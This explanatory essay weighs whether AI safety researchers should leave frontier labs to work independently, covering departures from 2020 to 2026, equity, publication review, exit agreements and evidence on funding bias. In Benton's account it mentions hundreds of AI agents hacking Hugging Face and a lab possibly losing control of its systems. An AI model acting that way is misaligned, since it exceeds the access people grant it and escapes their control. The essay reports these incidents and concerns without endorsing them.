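# Leaving AI labs to do safety research outside: the conflict-of-interest argument and its limits

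## What is the dispute, and who has left AI labs over it?

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. They employ safety researchers, who study how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Since about 2020 a number of researchers have left, and some have taken up similar work at nonprofits, universities or government institutes. One argument for leaving is that nobody can judge their own employer impartially. Those who disagree reply that the evidence about a lab's models is inside the lab, so a researcher who leaves gains independence but loses access to much of that evidence. The dispute is over whether losing independence or losing access is worse, and for which kinds of work.

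### The work, the pay and the outside posts

"Safety research" at a lab covers several different jobs. Alignment researchers look for training methods that make a model do what its developers intend. Evaluators test a new model for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, and for bad behavior, such as deceiving its users. Policy researchers study regulation and advise executives. Some of this work is published in a system card, which a lab releases with a new model to describe the tests it ran, or in a risk report, in which the lab explains how dangerous it thinks its models are and why. The people who write these documents work for the company whose product they assess, and the public often has little other evidence about the product's safety.

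Labs pay these people in salary and equity, meaning shares or rights to shares in the company. Employees usually earn the equity over several years, and while the company is private they can generally sell it only when the company arranges a sale. Huamani (2026) reported in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to list their shares in 2026. Fortune (2026) pointed out that each would have to disclose its risks to investors in a prospectus, perhaps including existential ones. A safety researcher who holds equity could therefore gain or lose money depending on how investors react to claims that the researcher helps to assess.

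METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems and reviews labs' risk reports, is the employer outside the labs that comes up most often in this dispute. Universities and governments also hire safety researchers. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK government's AI institute, had earlier worked at OpenAI, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). People also move into labs. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced a move from a grantmaker to a lab.

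### The two arguments

A conflict of interest is a situation in which a secondary interest, such as pay or loyalty, could distort a judgement that ought to serve another purpose. The conflict exists whether or not the distortion occurs. A judge who owns shares in a company steps aside from that company's cases, and nobody has to show that the judge would have ruled wrongly. Calling a lab's safety researcher conflicted therefore describes the researcher's position, though people often hear it as an accusation of dishonesty.

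The argument for working outside runs like this:

1. Employment at a frontier lab gives a safety researcher interests (pay, equity, friendships, a career) that compete with the aim of judging accurately how dangerous the lab's models and plans are.
2. Those interests distort the researcher's judgement, or they lead other people to discount it.
3. Some claims about safety are of use only if they come from judges who are impartial and whom others can see to be impartial.
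4. So people outside the labs should do some of the safety work.

Premise 2 joins two claims with "or", and they need different evidence. Distortion is a psychological effect, and a study could in principle find that it is small. Discounting depends on how audiences behave, and they can discount even a researcher whose judgement is sound. Someone who thinks lab researchers are fair-minded could therefore still accept the conclusion because regulators won't believe those researchers.

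Premise 3 limits the argument to certain kinds of work. If a lab employee invents a better way to detect deception in a model, other researchers can test the method, so the inventor's motives hardly matter. But if the same employee concludes that a new model is safe enough to release, that conclusion is largely a judgement based on thin evidence, some of which nobody else can inspect, so the audience has to trust the employee. The case for outside work is therefore much stronger for safety judgements like this, and for advice on how governments should regulate the employer, than for technical inventions.

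The counterargument about access fits the same form:

1. To judge how dangerous a frontier model is, a researcher needs information that the lab holds: unreleased models, training methods, records of incidents, the uses that staff make of the model internally.
2. Labs give this information to employees and, at their own discretion, to few others.
3. A judge who lacks the information will make mistakes, and impartiality does nothing to correct them.
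4. So people inside the labs must do some of the safety work.

Both conclusions contain the word "some", so a person can hold both, and many do. People still disagree about who should do which task and how large the two kinds of error are. The access argument is weakest at premise 2, because that premise describes a choice labs could change by letting outsiders in, or that a law could require them to change.

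### Departures from 2020 to 2024

The people who left gave four kinds of reasons: concern about their own bias, the freedom to publish or speak, distrust of the company, and a better use of their time. The earliest well-known case was a dispute over publication review, a company's right to approve, delay or block what its staff publish. Timnit Gebru co-led Google's AI ethics team until December 2020, when managers told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove its Google employees' names. She set conditions for complying, and Google ended her employment (Google called it a resignation, Gebru a firing). A year later she founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, a nonprofit where researchers could choose and publish their work free of a technology company's influence.

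By contrast, Paul Christiano made no accusation against OpenAI when he left in January 2021. He had led work on aligning language models there and wanted to spend his time on more theoretical questions. He founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) the same year. His departure mattered a good deal later, because ARC built a team to test labs' models, and that team became METR.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies current AI, left Google in May 2023. He said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how his words would affect Google, and added that Google had acted very responsibly. By his own account, he had a narrow conflict of interest. His job affected what he felt free to say, but he did not report that Google had changed what he believed.

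Distrust of the company became a prominent reason for leaving OpenAI in 2024. Jan Leike and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, who headed the team for controlling future superhuman systems, resigned in May, and Leike wrote publicly that safety had come second to products. In August, Fortune (2024) named eight more departures, including the cofounder John Schulman, and reported the view of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that resignations had decimated the safety staff. But Leike and Schulman both went to Anthropic, which is also a frontier lab. Someone who distrusts one company can move to another, so distrust of that company is a reason to leave the labs altogether only for someone who thinks the others are no better.

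These counts of departures are poor evidence of why people left. Gizmodo listed the OpenAI safety leaders who left between 2024 and 2026 and compared the job to drumming for Spinal Tap, the fictional band that keeps losing its drummers. That comparison fits the turnover, whatever the reasons for it. Several of those who left in 2024 gave no reason, at a time when OpenAI's exit agreements restricted criticism of the company.

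### Miles Brundage's letter

Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in October 2024 after more than six years, gives the fullest first-person statement of the bias argument. He had been a research scientist on the policy team, then head of policy research, and finally senior advisor for AGI readiness. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, though Brundage finds the term overloaded.) His teams started OpenAI's external red teaming programme, in which outsiders attack a model to find its faults, and drove the company's first several system cards. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, he wrote that he wanted to influence AI's development from outside the industry, and gave three reasons that he declined to rank.

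One reason was what he gave up by staying, mostly research he could not do or could not publish. OpenAI had become so prominent, and so many people checked its outputs from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on all the topics he cared about. He considered some publication limits reasonable in industry and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's publication review policy, but he thought the limits had become too restrictive.

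Another was bias. Brundage wrote that it is difficult to be impartial about an organisation while belonging to it and working closely with its people every day. He had tried, and was sure that some bias had crept in anyway. He also thought that people were right to question policy ideas from industry given the financial conflicts of interest, and that his job affected how others took what he said. He therefore accepted both halves of premise 2, the distortion and the discounting. He also accepted the conclusion that policy debates needed more voices independent of industry, and he planned to be one. His letter is good evidence that a thoughtful insider felt biased by his position, but it doesn't show how strong the effect was, because he named no case in which bias had changed one of his conclusions.

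Brundage's remaining reason for leaving was that he had finished much of what he came to OpenAI to do. He had already told the executives and the board what he thought the gaps were in the company's readiness for AGI. He expected to achieve more from outside on the world's readiness, which includes the regulation of OpenAI.

Later in the letter, Brundage describes the same discounting problem with claims about the pace of AI progress. He believed that capabilities were improving very quickly and that policymakers had to act with more urgency, but he noted that people often dismiss this claim as hype when it comes from industry. Lab employees are usually suspected of playing down danger, but here the audience suspects them of promoting the product, so their alarming claims lose credibility along with their reassuring ones. Brundage had come to care about this because he had changed his mind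 about the importance of timing. A few years earlier he had argued that forecasting AI's arrival was not necessarily a good use of time, since many policies made sense whatever the date. By 2024 he thought that most policymakers would not act unless they saw the situation as urgent. If he was right, it is quite valuable for policymakers to hear about the pace of progress from someone they believe.

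Brundage expected that leaving would give him more credibility but less information about the most advanced systems. He thought the loss would be modest, because public information was already enough to justify urgency and he saw no large gap between what the labs had and what anyone could use. The case for leaving gets weaker as that gap grows, and his estimate of it, made about October 2024, may not hold for later years.

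He also did not urge his colleagues to follow him. In the letter's question-and-answer section, he wrote that in many or most cases people should work at OpenAI, and he singled out safety and security work as especially valuable. He thought that some kinds of policy research are better done externally, and that this is likely true more often for policy research than for safety and security work. He still wanted some independent safety research, and some people inside OpenAI to push for good policy. This is roughly the division we would expect from premise 3, with people working outside the labs when the value of their work depends on the audience's trust.

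Other people interpreted the departure more pessimistically. Brundage had written that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, and that the world was not ready either. OpenAI was also breaking up his team and moving its members to other groups. Obsolete's *End of an Era* took his exit as a further sign that the OpenAI its observers had known was dead. Brundage's own letter is much milder, and it would be a mistake to read it as an expression of distrust. He doubted that OpenAI's leaders would dispute his view on readiness, distinguished being unready from being off track, and welcomed recent additions to the board and the company's growing investment in safety. But he wrote the letter while still employed at OpenAI, with his last day due that Friday, and he thanked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, among those who had commented on drafts. By Brundage's own argument,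 readers should discount his praise somewhat, though it may well have been sincere.

OpenAI offered Brundage's next venture money, credits for using its models and early access to new ones, and assured him that it would not ask to review his work before publication. Brundage had not decided whether to accept. The offer would let him do work he otherwise couldn't, but it might compromise his independence or the appearance of it.

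Researchers continued to leave AI labs over publishing limits in 2025, when the economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI and the security researcher Nicholas Carlini moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic.

### The departures of 2026

Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safety staff in February 2026. Global News reported that he was leaving over fears for a world "in peril" from several connected crises, including AI. He remarked that he had found it hard at Anthropic to let values govern actions, but the fear he gave as his reason for leaving was for the world at large. He also wrote that he had achieved what he hoped to at Anthropic, felt called to writing and wanted to pursue a degree in poetry, so he was not leaving to do safety research elsewhere.

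The resignation that drew the most attention was that of Jacob Coxon, who did not work in safety research. He worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, in which it learns from a vast body of text, and had spent three years in research at OpenAI and Anthropic. On 8 September he wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and Huamani reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Coxon accused each company of caring more about beating its rivals than about safety. He insisted that his fears were not a marketing stunt, which suggests that he had met the same suspicion of hype that bothered Brundage. According to a headline in the International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026), he also gave up his Anthropic equity. This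 matters for the conflict-of-interest argument because someone who leaves a lab but keeps its shares still has a financial interest in it.

Joe Benton led a safety research team at Anthropic and left about two weeks before Coxon's posts prompted him to explain why. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote that competition pushes every AI company, not just Anthropic, to spend too little on safety. He thought it was partly luck that Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as the one in which hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked the AI firm Hugging Face.

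He did not claim that working at Anthropic had warped his judgement or his colleagues'. If anything his account counts against the simplest version of the bias argument. Many of his former colleagues, he wrote, are terrified by the risks of the systems they build, and his former manager, Evan Hubinger, puts the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%. People who talk like this have not persuaded themselves that all is well. In Benton's telling they feel trapped: if they stop, less conscientious people take their place, and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. An impartial assessor in the same chair would face the same trap. (A subtler bias could survive all this. An employee might see the danger clearly and still overrate the good that staying does.)

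Benton said he joined METR because he doubted that governments would find the will to restrain AI development while the frontier remained "invisible to everyone outside the companies". He thought a lab could lose control of its systems, or set off a runaway cycle of AI improving AI, and the public might never know. He wanted to show that independent checks are possible, and he called for companies to report incidents and near-misses, disclose how fast their AI capabilities are growing, and submit their safety frameworks to outside assessment. Unlike Brundage, who thought in 2024 that an outsider could see most of what mattered, Benton thought in 2026 that an outsider could see very little, and he left anyway. He accepted the first two premises of the access argument and treated them as a problem to fix from outside.

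Josh Engels, who had worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind, joined METR at the same time. The International Business Times reported that both men would investigate incidents where AI systems stray from human instructions or intentions, and wanted more transparency about them. So Engels's public reason for moving also concerned transparency.

David Robinson's exit from OpenAI followed on 3 October, with an essay in *The Atlantic*. In three and a half years there, he had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches. He objected to the company's method of releasing a product, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards, writing that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) relayed his argument that this approach guarantees periodic failures, and that the failures grow as the systems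 become more capable. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, reported that he wanted AI companies to be run more like nuclear power plants, with layers of backup and slow planning so that one human mistake cannot cause a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

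Robinson called his former colleagues smart and hard-working people who try to make good choices. The press quoted him on haste and culture but not on partiality. He left amid reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, though Bot Mutiny noted that there was no reported connection between the two.

Another account from 2026 does concern bias, and its author was also not a safety researcher. Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, came to lead a team working on internal research infrastructure, and quit in late August 2026, partly over doubts that Anthropic's existence made the world better off. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) described a form of motivated reasoning that does not involve money. Anthropic's staff believe that their company is more likely than its rivals to do good, so keeping it ahead looks like altruism. Viewing the rivals more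 generously becomes uncomfortable because it would weaken the case for their own work. Zarkesh had begun to question Anthropic's effect on the world while still working there, but recognised the full extent of this reasoning only after leaving.

This is more specific than Brundage's admission, and it suggests that giving up equity would not remove the whole conflict. But it has an obvious weakness as evidence. Zarkesh spent the three months after leaving in hundreds of conversations with employees of other labs, AI safety people and journalists. Talking to different people can change a person's opinions in either direction, and someone who has just given up a lot to leave also has a motive to find the decision justified.

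The table sorts the people above by the reasons they gave in public.

| Who left | Own bias | Freedom to publish or speak | Distrust of the company or the race | Better use of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gebru, Google, 2020 | | Yes | | |
| Christiano, OpenAI, 2021 | | | | Yes |
| Hinton, Google, 2023 | | Yes | | |
| Leike, OpenAI, 2024 | | | Yes | |
| Brundage, OpenAI, 2024 | Yes | Yes | | Yes |
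| Sharma, Anthropic, 2026 | | | | Yes |
| Benton, Anthropic, 2026 | | | Yes | Yes |
| Engels, Google DeepMind, 2026 | | | | Yes |
| Zarkesh, Anthropic, 2026 | Noticed after leaving | | Yes | |
| Coxon, Anthropic, 2026 | | | Yes | |
| Robinson, OpenAI, 2026 | | | Yes | |

Of these eleven people, only Brundage gave his own bias as a reason to leave, and he also gave two other reasons. The sorting is rough, but no reasonable re-sorting would make bias the common motive. Benton and Engels want to make the labs visible to outsiders, which fits "better use of time" only loosely, and Sharma's fear for the world fits none of the columns. Bias could still be common, since people are bad at noticing their own and a resignation letter is an awkward place to confess that one's past work was slanted. So although the letters are decent evidence about why people leave, they are weak evidence about whether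 premise 2 is true.

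## How could working at a lab bias a safety researcher?

Working at a lab could distort which questions a researcher chooses, what they conclude, or what the public gets to read. Any of these can happen without the others. Lab rules may keep alarming results private even when the researcher's judgement is sound, and someone free to publish anything may have stopped asking awkward questions. Bias can arise in six main ways, and leaving the lab prevents some of them better than others.

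| Route | What it mainly distorts | Does leaving remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Equity and pay | Judgement | Only if the researcher also sells or gives up the shares |
| Publication review | What is published, and through that the choice of question | Yes, unless a new employer or contract brings it back |
| Legal limits on speech | What is published | Often not, and some begin on departure |
| Loyalty and shared assumptions | Judgement and choice of question | Partly, and slowly |
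| Hopes of promotion or influence | Choice of question, and how firmly the researcher states a finding | Partly |
| Selection of who joins and stays | The balance of opinion among staff | No, and departures can make it worse |

### Equity and pay

In a hypothetical example, a researcher holds $2 million of shares in a lab and has to decide whether a test result reveals a dangerous flaw in a new model. If reporting the flaw would cut the company's value by 5%, the researcher would lose $100,000.

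A single finding would rarely move the price that much. KTVU's *Live updates* put OpenAI's value at $852 billion in 2026, so a 5% fall would erase about $43 billion. Most safety findings lead to a fix or a delay, which costs far less. Investors already expect new models to have flaws, so the price reflects many of them. Investors and a private company also agree on a share price only at occasional funding rounds, and the flaw may be gone by the next one. If the researcher sees a 1% chance that the finding costs the company 5% of its value, the expected personal loss is only $1,000.

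So equity gives a researcher only a weak reason to slant any one result, but a much stronger reason to want the company to keep growing. OpenAI's valuation was $157 billion in October 2024 (Meyer 2024, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*). Ignoring dilution, shares worth $2 million at the 2026 valuation were worth about $370,000 then. The gain of roughly $1.6 million is 16 times the loss in the illustration. We should therefore expect equity to bias researchers mostly on big questions, such as whether the lab should pause development or support strict regulation.

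People argued about this in November 2025 under Carlsmith's post announcing his move to Anthropic, where he would help design the character of its model, Claude. One commenter asked why he felt comfortable taking any equity. The commenter thought that, as a basic precaution, people who evaluate whether further training or release is safe shouldn't stand to lose huge sums if their evaluation suggests it isn't.

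An Anthropic employee who holds equity replied that it barely affected their decisions. They had pledged half of it to charity without finding the choice hard, and could not recall ever thinking about its value while arguing internally for something commercially costly. They thought a person's social and professional surroundings distort judgement far more, and guessed that choosing to live in Berkeley or San Francisco matters at least ten times as much as the equity. When another commenter objected that people don't notice everything that influences them, the employee accepted that outsiders had reason to worry about this, and listed other pressures that did seem real: a stable high-status job, fear of hurting people's feelings, and the attraction of having inside information.

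The objection seems right to me as a point about introspection, but it leaves the comparison standing. If colleagues matter more than shares, then a lab that paid its safety staff entirely in cash would still have most of the problem. (One participant concluded that researchers should refuse the equity and also make a plan for resisting their friends' opinions.)

Pledging shares to charity doesn't remove the interest either, as the employee acknowledged. According to the same thread, Anthropic matches early employees' donations three to one on up to half of their equity. Suppose the researcher in the illustration pledges $1 million of shares and the match also comes in shares. Charities then stand to receive $4 million and the researcher keeps $1 million. A 5% fall in the share price would cost the charities $200,000 and the researcher $50,000. After the pledge, a researcher who cares a lot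 about those charities has more reason than before to want the share price to stay high.

Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real but said he would accept the shares for now, partly for what he could donate and partly for his own security, freedom and family. He planned to manage his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see the shares lose value, and to reconsider as he learned more about his role. He noted that a cash salary can also bias people, since employees who annoy the wrong managers may lose it. He was unsure what the general rule should be. Paying safety staff the same total in cash would remove their stake in the share price. But pressing them to give up equity for nothing would make safety jobs less attractive than jobs building more capable models, at least to people who care about both safety and money.

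### Publication review

Nicholas Carlini spent seven years at Google Brain and then Google DeepMind. In *Career Update* (2025), he wrote that getting papers approved had become considerably harder over several years, and that he could no longer do the work he thought most important. He blamed DeepMind's leadership and praised his colleagues and direct managers. He thought that research on security flaws should be open by default, and that scientific papers should be free of publicity and legal hedging.

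Outsiders would not have guessed any of this, because Carlini kept publishing. He wrote that he managed it only by forcing his way through, regardless of the rules. A steady flow of papers is therefore poor evidence that a lab's review is light, since outsiders cannot see the papers that less stubborn or less eminent researchers gave up on. Carlini kept the specifics of his complaints inside the company, so his account doesn't help us count those papers. A researcher who expects a fight over one topic may also choose another, so publication rules can affect which questions researchers study.

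Carlini had potential funders for a new security nonprofit and briefly considered a university, but he joined Anthropic for a year, mainly because he could influence the design of frontier models before release. He also thought he was better at technical work than at advising, and he could quit a company after two months without wasting donors' money. He believed Anthropic's staff shared his approach to publishing safety research, but admitted he had received special treatment and did not know whether anyone else would get the same assurances.

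Carlsmith also negotiated terms for what he publishes. He needs Anthropic's approval to publish writing specifically about his work there. He can write freely on other subjects, including AI, as long as he makes clear that he speaks for himself, and he keeps the communications staff informed of his plans. These terms are generous by the standards of most companies, but he still needs approval to write about the subject he has the most inside knowledge of, and he expected some informal pressure when writing about other subjects.

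A company can also discourage publication of work it has no right to review. Helen Toner sat on the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI while working at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. In October 2023 CSET published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper she co-wrote on how governments and companies can make their intentions about AI believable. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, the paper criticised the hype around ChatGPT and the "race to the bottom" on safety that it may have set off. It also praised Anthropic for initially holding back its own chatbot.

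Sam Altman rebuked Toner in an email, arguing that her paper put the company at risk while the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating it, according to Futurism, which relayed the *New York Times*. Toner later said that Altman then lied to other board members to try to push her out (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). The board dismissed Altman that November, he returned within days after staff threatened to quit, and Toner resigned. The paper was only one source of tension, according to Axios (2023), and Toner said the board was already talking seriously about firing him.

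Toner gives one side of a bitter dispute, and her case doesn't fully apply to researchers, because many companies would expect a director to raise criticism with the board first. Still, her job on the board was to oversee Altman, and an ordinary employee who saw how he reacted to her paper might reasonably decide to write about something else.

### Legal limits on speech

Nearly all lab employees agree to keep what they learn at work confidential. A non-disparagement agreement is much broader, because it forbids even criticism based on public facts. It restricts what researchers can say about the lab without changing their judgement of it.

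In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign such an agreement. According to the Vox passage quoted in Willison (2024), it banned them for life from criticising the company, and even admitting that the agreement existed was a violation. People who refused to sign, or who later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity (shares they had already earned). An employment lawyer quoted by Business Insider called this threat "egregious and unusual". *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* reproduces a clause against "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" made in a way calculated to harm the company's reputation. An accurate warning about safety could easily count as disparaging.

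Under the exit agreement, speaking out could cost the researcher the whole $2 million, compared with $100,000 (5%) for an unwelcome finding in the equity illustration.

Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign because he wanted to stay free to criticise OpenAI, though he was not yet sure what he would say. He estimated that the shares he expected to lose made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. He was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined. Jacob Hilton, another former employee, had signed a year earlier. In a post that Hetzner reproduced, he said he did so only to keep his equity.

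Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, that he had not known about the provision, and that he was embarrassed by it. A second Vox story questioned his account, citing former employees and leaked documents, including one from April 2023 that Altman had signed. Fortune (2025) reported that in a 2025 court filing, the former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov accused Altman of having "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the company's practices. Markov worked at Anthropic by then, so he also had a conflict of interest.

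On 23 May 2024, OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was also dropping the non-disparagement language from its exit paperwork and releasing former staff from the promise not to criticise it, except where OpenAI had made the same promise in return. NBC Los Angeles (2024) reported that the company apologised for "only changing this language now".

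These changes left the ordinary confidentiality agreements largely in place. When Kokotajlo and others issued a public warning about OpenAI in June 2024, Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that they made few specific allegations, and suggested that agreements they had signed as a condition of employment might be the reason. That is possible, but people who had few specific allegations to make would have issued much the same warning, so readers couldn't tell which explanation was right.

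Secret non-disparagement terms similarly make the evidence from everyone who leaves less reliable. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* counted only seven people who had publicly reported being free of the terms. If any other former employee praised the company or stayed silent about it, outsiders could not tell whether the reason was an opinion or a contract. Anthropic also once had secret non-disparagement agreements. Carlsmith, who thought this was bad, wrote that the company had discontinued them and no longer enforced the old ones.

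### Loyalty, shared assumptions and "moral seduction"

Researchers may come to believe whatever suits their employer without noticing it, though they can usually recognize the pressure from review rules and contracts. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) proposed a theory of how this happens to auditors, the outside accountants who check a company's financial reports. In their theory, which they called moral seduction, pressures to slant a conclusion build up gradually, and most professionals are unaware of them. An auditor is supposed to be independent of the client, but the client chooses the audit firm, pays it and can dismiss it, often buys consulting from it, and frequently hires its staff. Economists had mostly modelled an auditor who decides whether to collude with the client, but Moore and colleagues thought unconscious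 bias was far more common than deliberate corruption.

The theory starts from how people read evidence. Someone with a stake in a conclusion concentrates on the facts that support it and checks the other facts more harshly. An auditor also has only to approve accounts that somebody else drew up, and people endorse another person's biased proposal more readily than they make one themselves. Small concessions then grow:

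1. In the first year, the auditor lets a borderline accounting practice pass.
2. In the second, the client goes slightly over the line. Objecting now would raise doubts about the first decision, so the auditor looks away.
3. In the third, the auditor approves a clear violation to avoid admitting the earlier errors, hoping that the client will fix it before the next audit.
4. By the fourth, auditor and client are working together to hide what they did.

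Objecting brings a certain and immediate cost in income, status and disappointed colleagues. The cost of going along is uncertain and may never arrive.

The closest parallel at a lab is a researcher who helps decide whether a model is safe to release. Suppose a model scores slightly above a warning level on a noisy test, and the researcher accepts a plausible explanation for the score. When the next model scores a little higher, the researcher can reuse that explanation, and rejecting it would cast doubt on the previous release. This may happen more easily in AI safety than in accounting, because auditors can check against established rules, while labs largely write their own standards. Unlike an auditor, the researcher also works for the company being assessed.

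If the theory is right, a sincere assurance of objectivity is weak evidence of it. Moore and colleagues quoted an accountants' representative who told regulators, perhaps sincerely, that members of the profession "would never be influenced by our own personal financial well being". A search for incriminating emails would also miss the bias, since an unconsciously biased auditor has no corrupt intention to write down.

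The 2006 paper offers a theory and a review of other people's experiments, and it notes that researchers disagreed about whether consulting fees biased audits. One critic, Nelson, argued for trusting the profession and collecting more data before reforming it. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006) replied in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* that doing nothing was riskier, which is more an argument about policy than new evidence of bias. Experiments by Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave better support. Affiliation with an interested party shifted participants' private judgements as well as their public statements, even when they had clear incentives to be objective, so they apparently believed their own biased assessments. I think this is decent evidence that the mechanism exists, but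 the experiments can't show how strong it is in someone with years of expertise and firm prior views. Funding effects measured in other industries are a better guide to its size.

A lab's safety team could also reach the right conclusion and be overruled, a problem that less biased staff would not fix. Something similar happened at Arthur Andersen, the firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse. Andersen had an internal group whose job was to hold its auditors to high standards, but senior managers overruled the group's recommendations on Enron.

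Leaving a lab ends daily contact with colleagues there, but friendships survive and the next workplace has its own orthodoxy. A nonprofit full of people who think the labs are reckless could bias its staff in the other direction. Carlsmith worried about joining an echo chamber and about too many safety researchers gathering at Anthropic. He had already published many of his core views and planned to keep talking to people who disagreed with them. But he declined to promise that his opinions would never move towards those of his new colleagues, since he might learn that they were right. This openness is reasonable, but it makes the bias hard to detect, because a researcher who has learned from colleagues and one who has merely absorbed their assumptions will both say that joining the lab changed their mind.

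### Hopes of promotion or influence

A researcher who wants to make a lab safer needs managers to listen, and managers may stop listening to someone who objects to everything. It therefore makes sense to let small things go and save credibility for a crisis. The danger is that the researcher keeps holding back even when an objection is needed. Each silence seems sensible at the time, and the motive may be entirely altruistic, so the researcher has little reason to suspect a bias. The hope of promotion also encourages the researcher to choose questions whose answers managers can use, and to soften the wording of answers they won't like.

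Moore and colleagues cite research on accountability which found that people who must justify themselves to a powerful audience with known opinions tend to shift towards those opinions before they decide, often without realising it, and to collect reasons for their decisions afterwards. People think more self-critically when they answer to experts whose respect they need and whose views they can't guess. A lab could get some of this benefit by having its safety staff defend their conclusions to reviewers outside the management chain.

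A researcher who quits a lab can no longer hope for promotion there, but may still want to influence the lab and could later take another job there. Moore and colleagues count an auditor's hope of working for the client as a threat to independence, and the same hope could affect an outside evaluator who has never worked at an AI company.

### Who joins and who stays

A lab's safety staff could be unrepresentative even if working there never changed anyone's mind. Suppose five researchers put the chance of their company causing a catastrophe at 2%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 60%. The average is about 21%. If the most worried one resigns, the average drops to about 12%, though nobody has changed their estimate. Meyer reported that by August 2024, around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left within a few months. If those who trusted the company least were the most likely to leave, the remaining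 staff would have become more trusting on average. A researcher who leaves to be independent may therefore make the lab's internal debate more one-sided.

The obvious reply is that selection also works in the opposite direction. People usually go into safety research because they already think AI is dangerous, labs hire them knowing this, and many go on saying so in public. Carlsmith said in his announcement that the technology Anthropic and its competitors are building has a double-digit probability of destroying humanity's future. He also said that Anthropic itself had a serious chance of causing or playing an important role in such a disaster, and that no company had an adequate plan for avoiding it. Benton, too, described his former colleagues as terrified. If pay and loyalty made people complacent about AI in general, we should not see statements like these from people who work at labs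 or are about to.

I think this reply works against the crude claim that lab employees cannot admit danger, but is much weaker against the claim that they misjudge their own employer. Someone can think the overall risk is high and still be too confident that their own lab reduces it. Their estimate of the risk may even encourage that confidence, since the more dangerous the race looks, the more important it seems to have a careful company in it. Before his first day at Anthropic, Carlsmith published his view that the company was probably good for the world on balance, though he was less sure than he would have liked. Working there can't have produced that view, but people who hold it are much more likely to take the job.

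## What happened in other fields when companies paid the researchers?

### Drug trials

Drug trials are the best place to measure how much company money changes the work of experienced professionals. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains that most trial reports declare who paid, and that trials within one area of medicine are often similar enough for analysts to pool. Since the mid-1990s, researchers have compared company-funded trials with others to look for a funding effect, which is a tendency of company-funded research to reach conclusions that favour the funder.

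Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017), in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, combined 75 papers that had made this comparison, covering more than 8,000 trials. They wrote the review for Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence. Company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 of every 100 independent trials favour a drug, the first ratio implies that about 64 of every 100 company trials do. Roughly a fifth of the favourable results in company trials are therefore in excess of the independent rate. The effect is real, but company trials still have considerable value as evidence.

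By the usual checklist, companies run their trials at least as carefully as other researchers do. Lundh and colleagues found no difference in how the two groups randomised patients, concealed the assignment, followed patients up or selected outcomes to report. Company trials were better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who receives the drug. The gap must therefore come from something the checklist doesn't cover. For example, a company can compare its drug with a weak rival in a trial that meets every item on the checklist.

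Funders weren't assigned at random, and companies may pay for trials mainly when they already have good reason to expect success. That could explain favorable results without any bias. But it doesn't explain the review's other finding that conclusions matched results less often in company trials (a ratio of 0.83, from six papers), because a conclusion should fit the data however good the drug is. Lundh and colleagues graded their evidence on conclusions as low quality, compared with moderate for results. Still, it suggests that some of the bias enters when people interpret the numbers. People deciding whether an AI model is safe to release also exercise much of their discretion in interpreting results.

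Results tend to favour a company more often when it is more closely involved in the research. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena et al., 2023) found that 92% of trials funded only by industry favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80% of trials that combined industry money with other funding. A lab's safety researchers are employees, so the trials funded only by industry are probably the closer comparison.

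### Pollution audits in Gujarat

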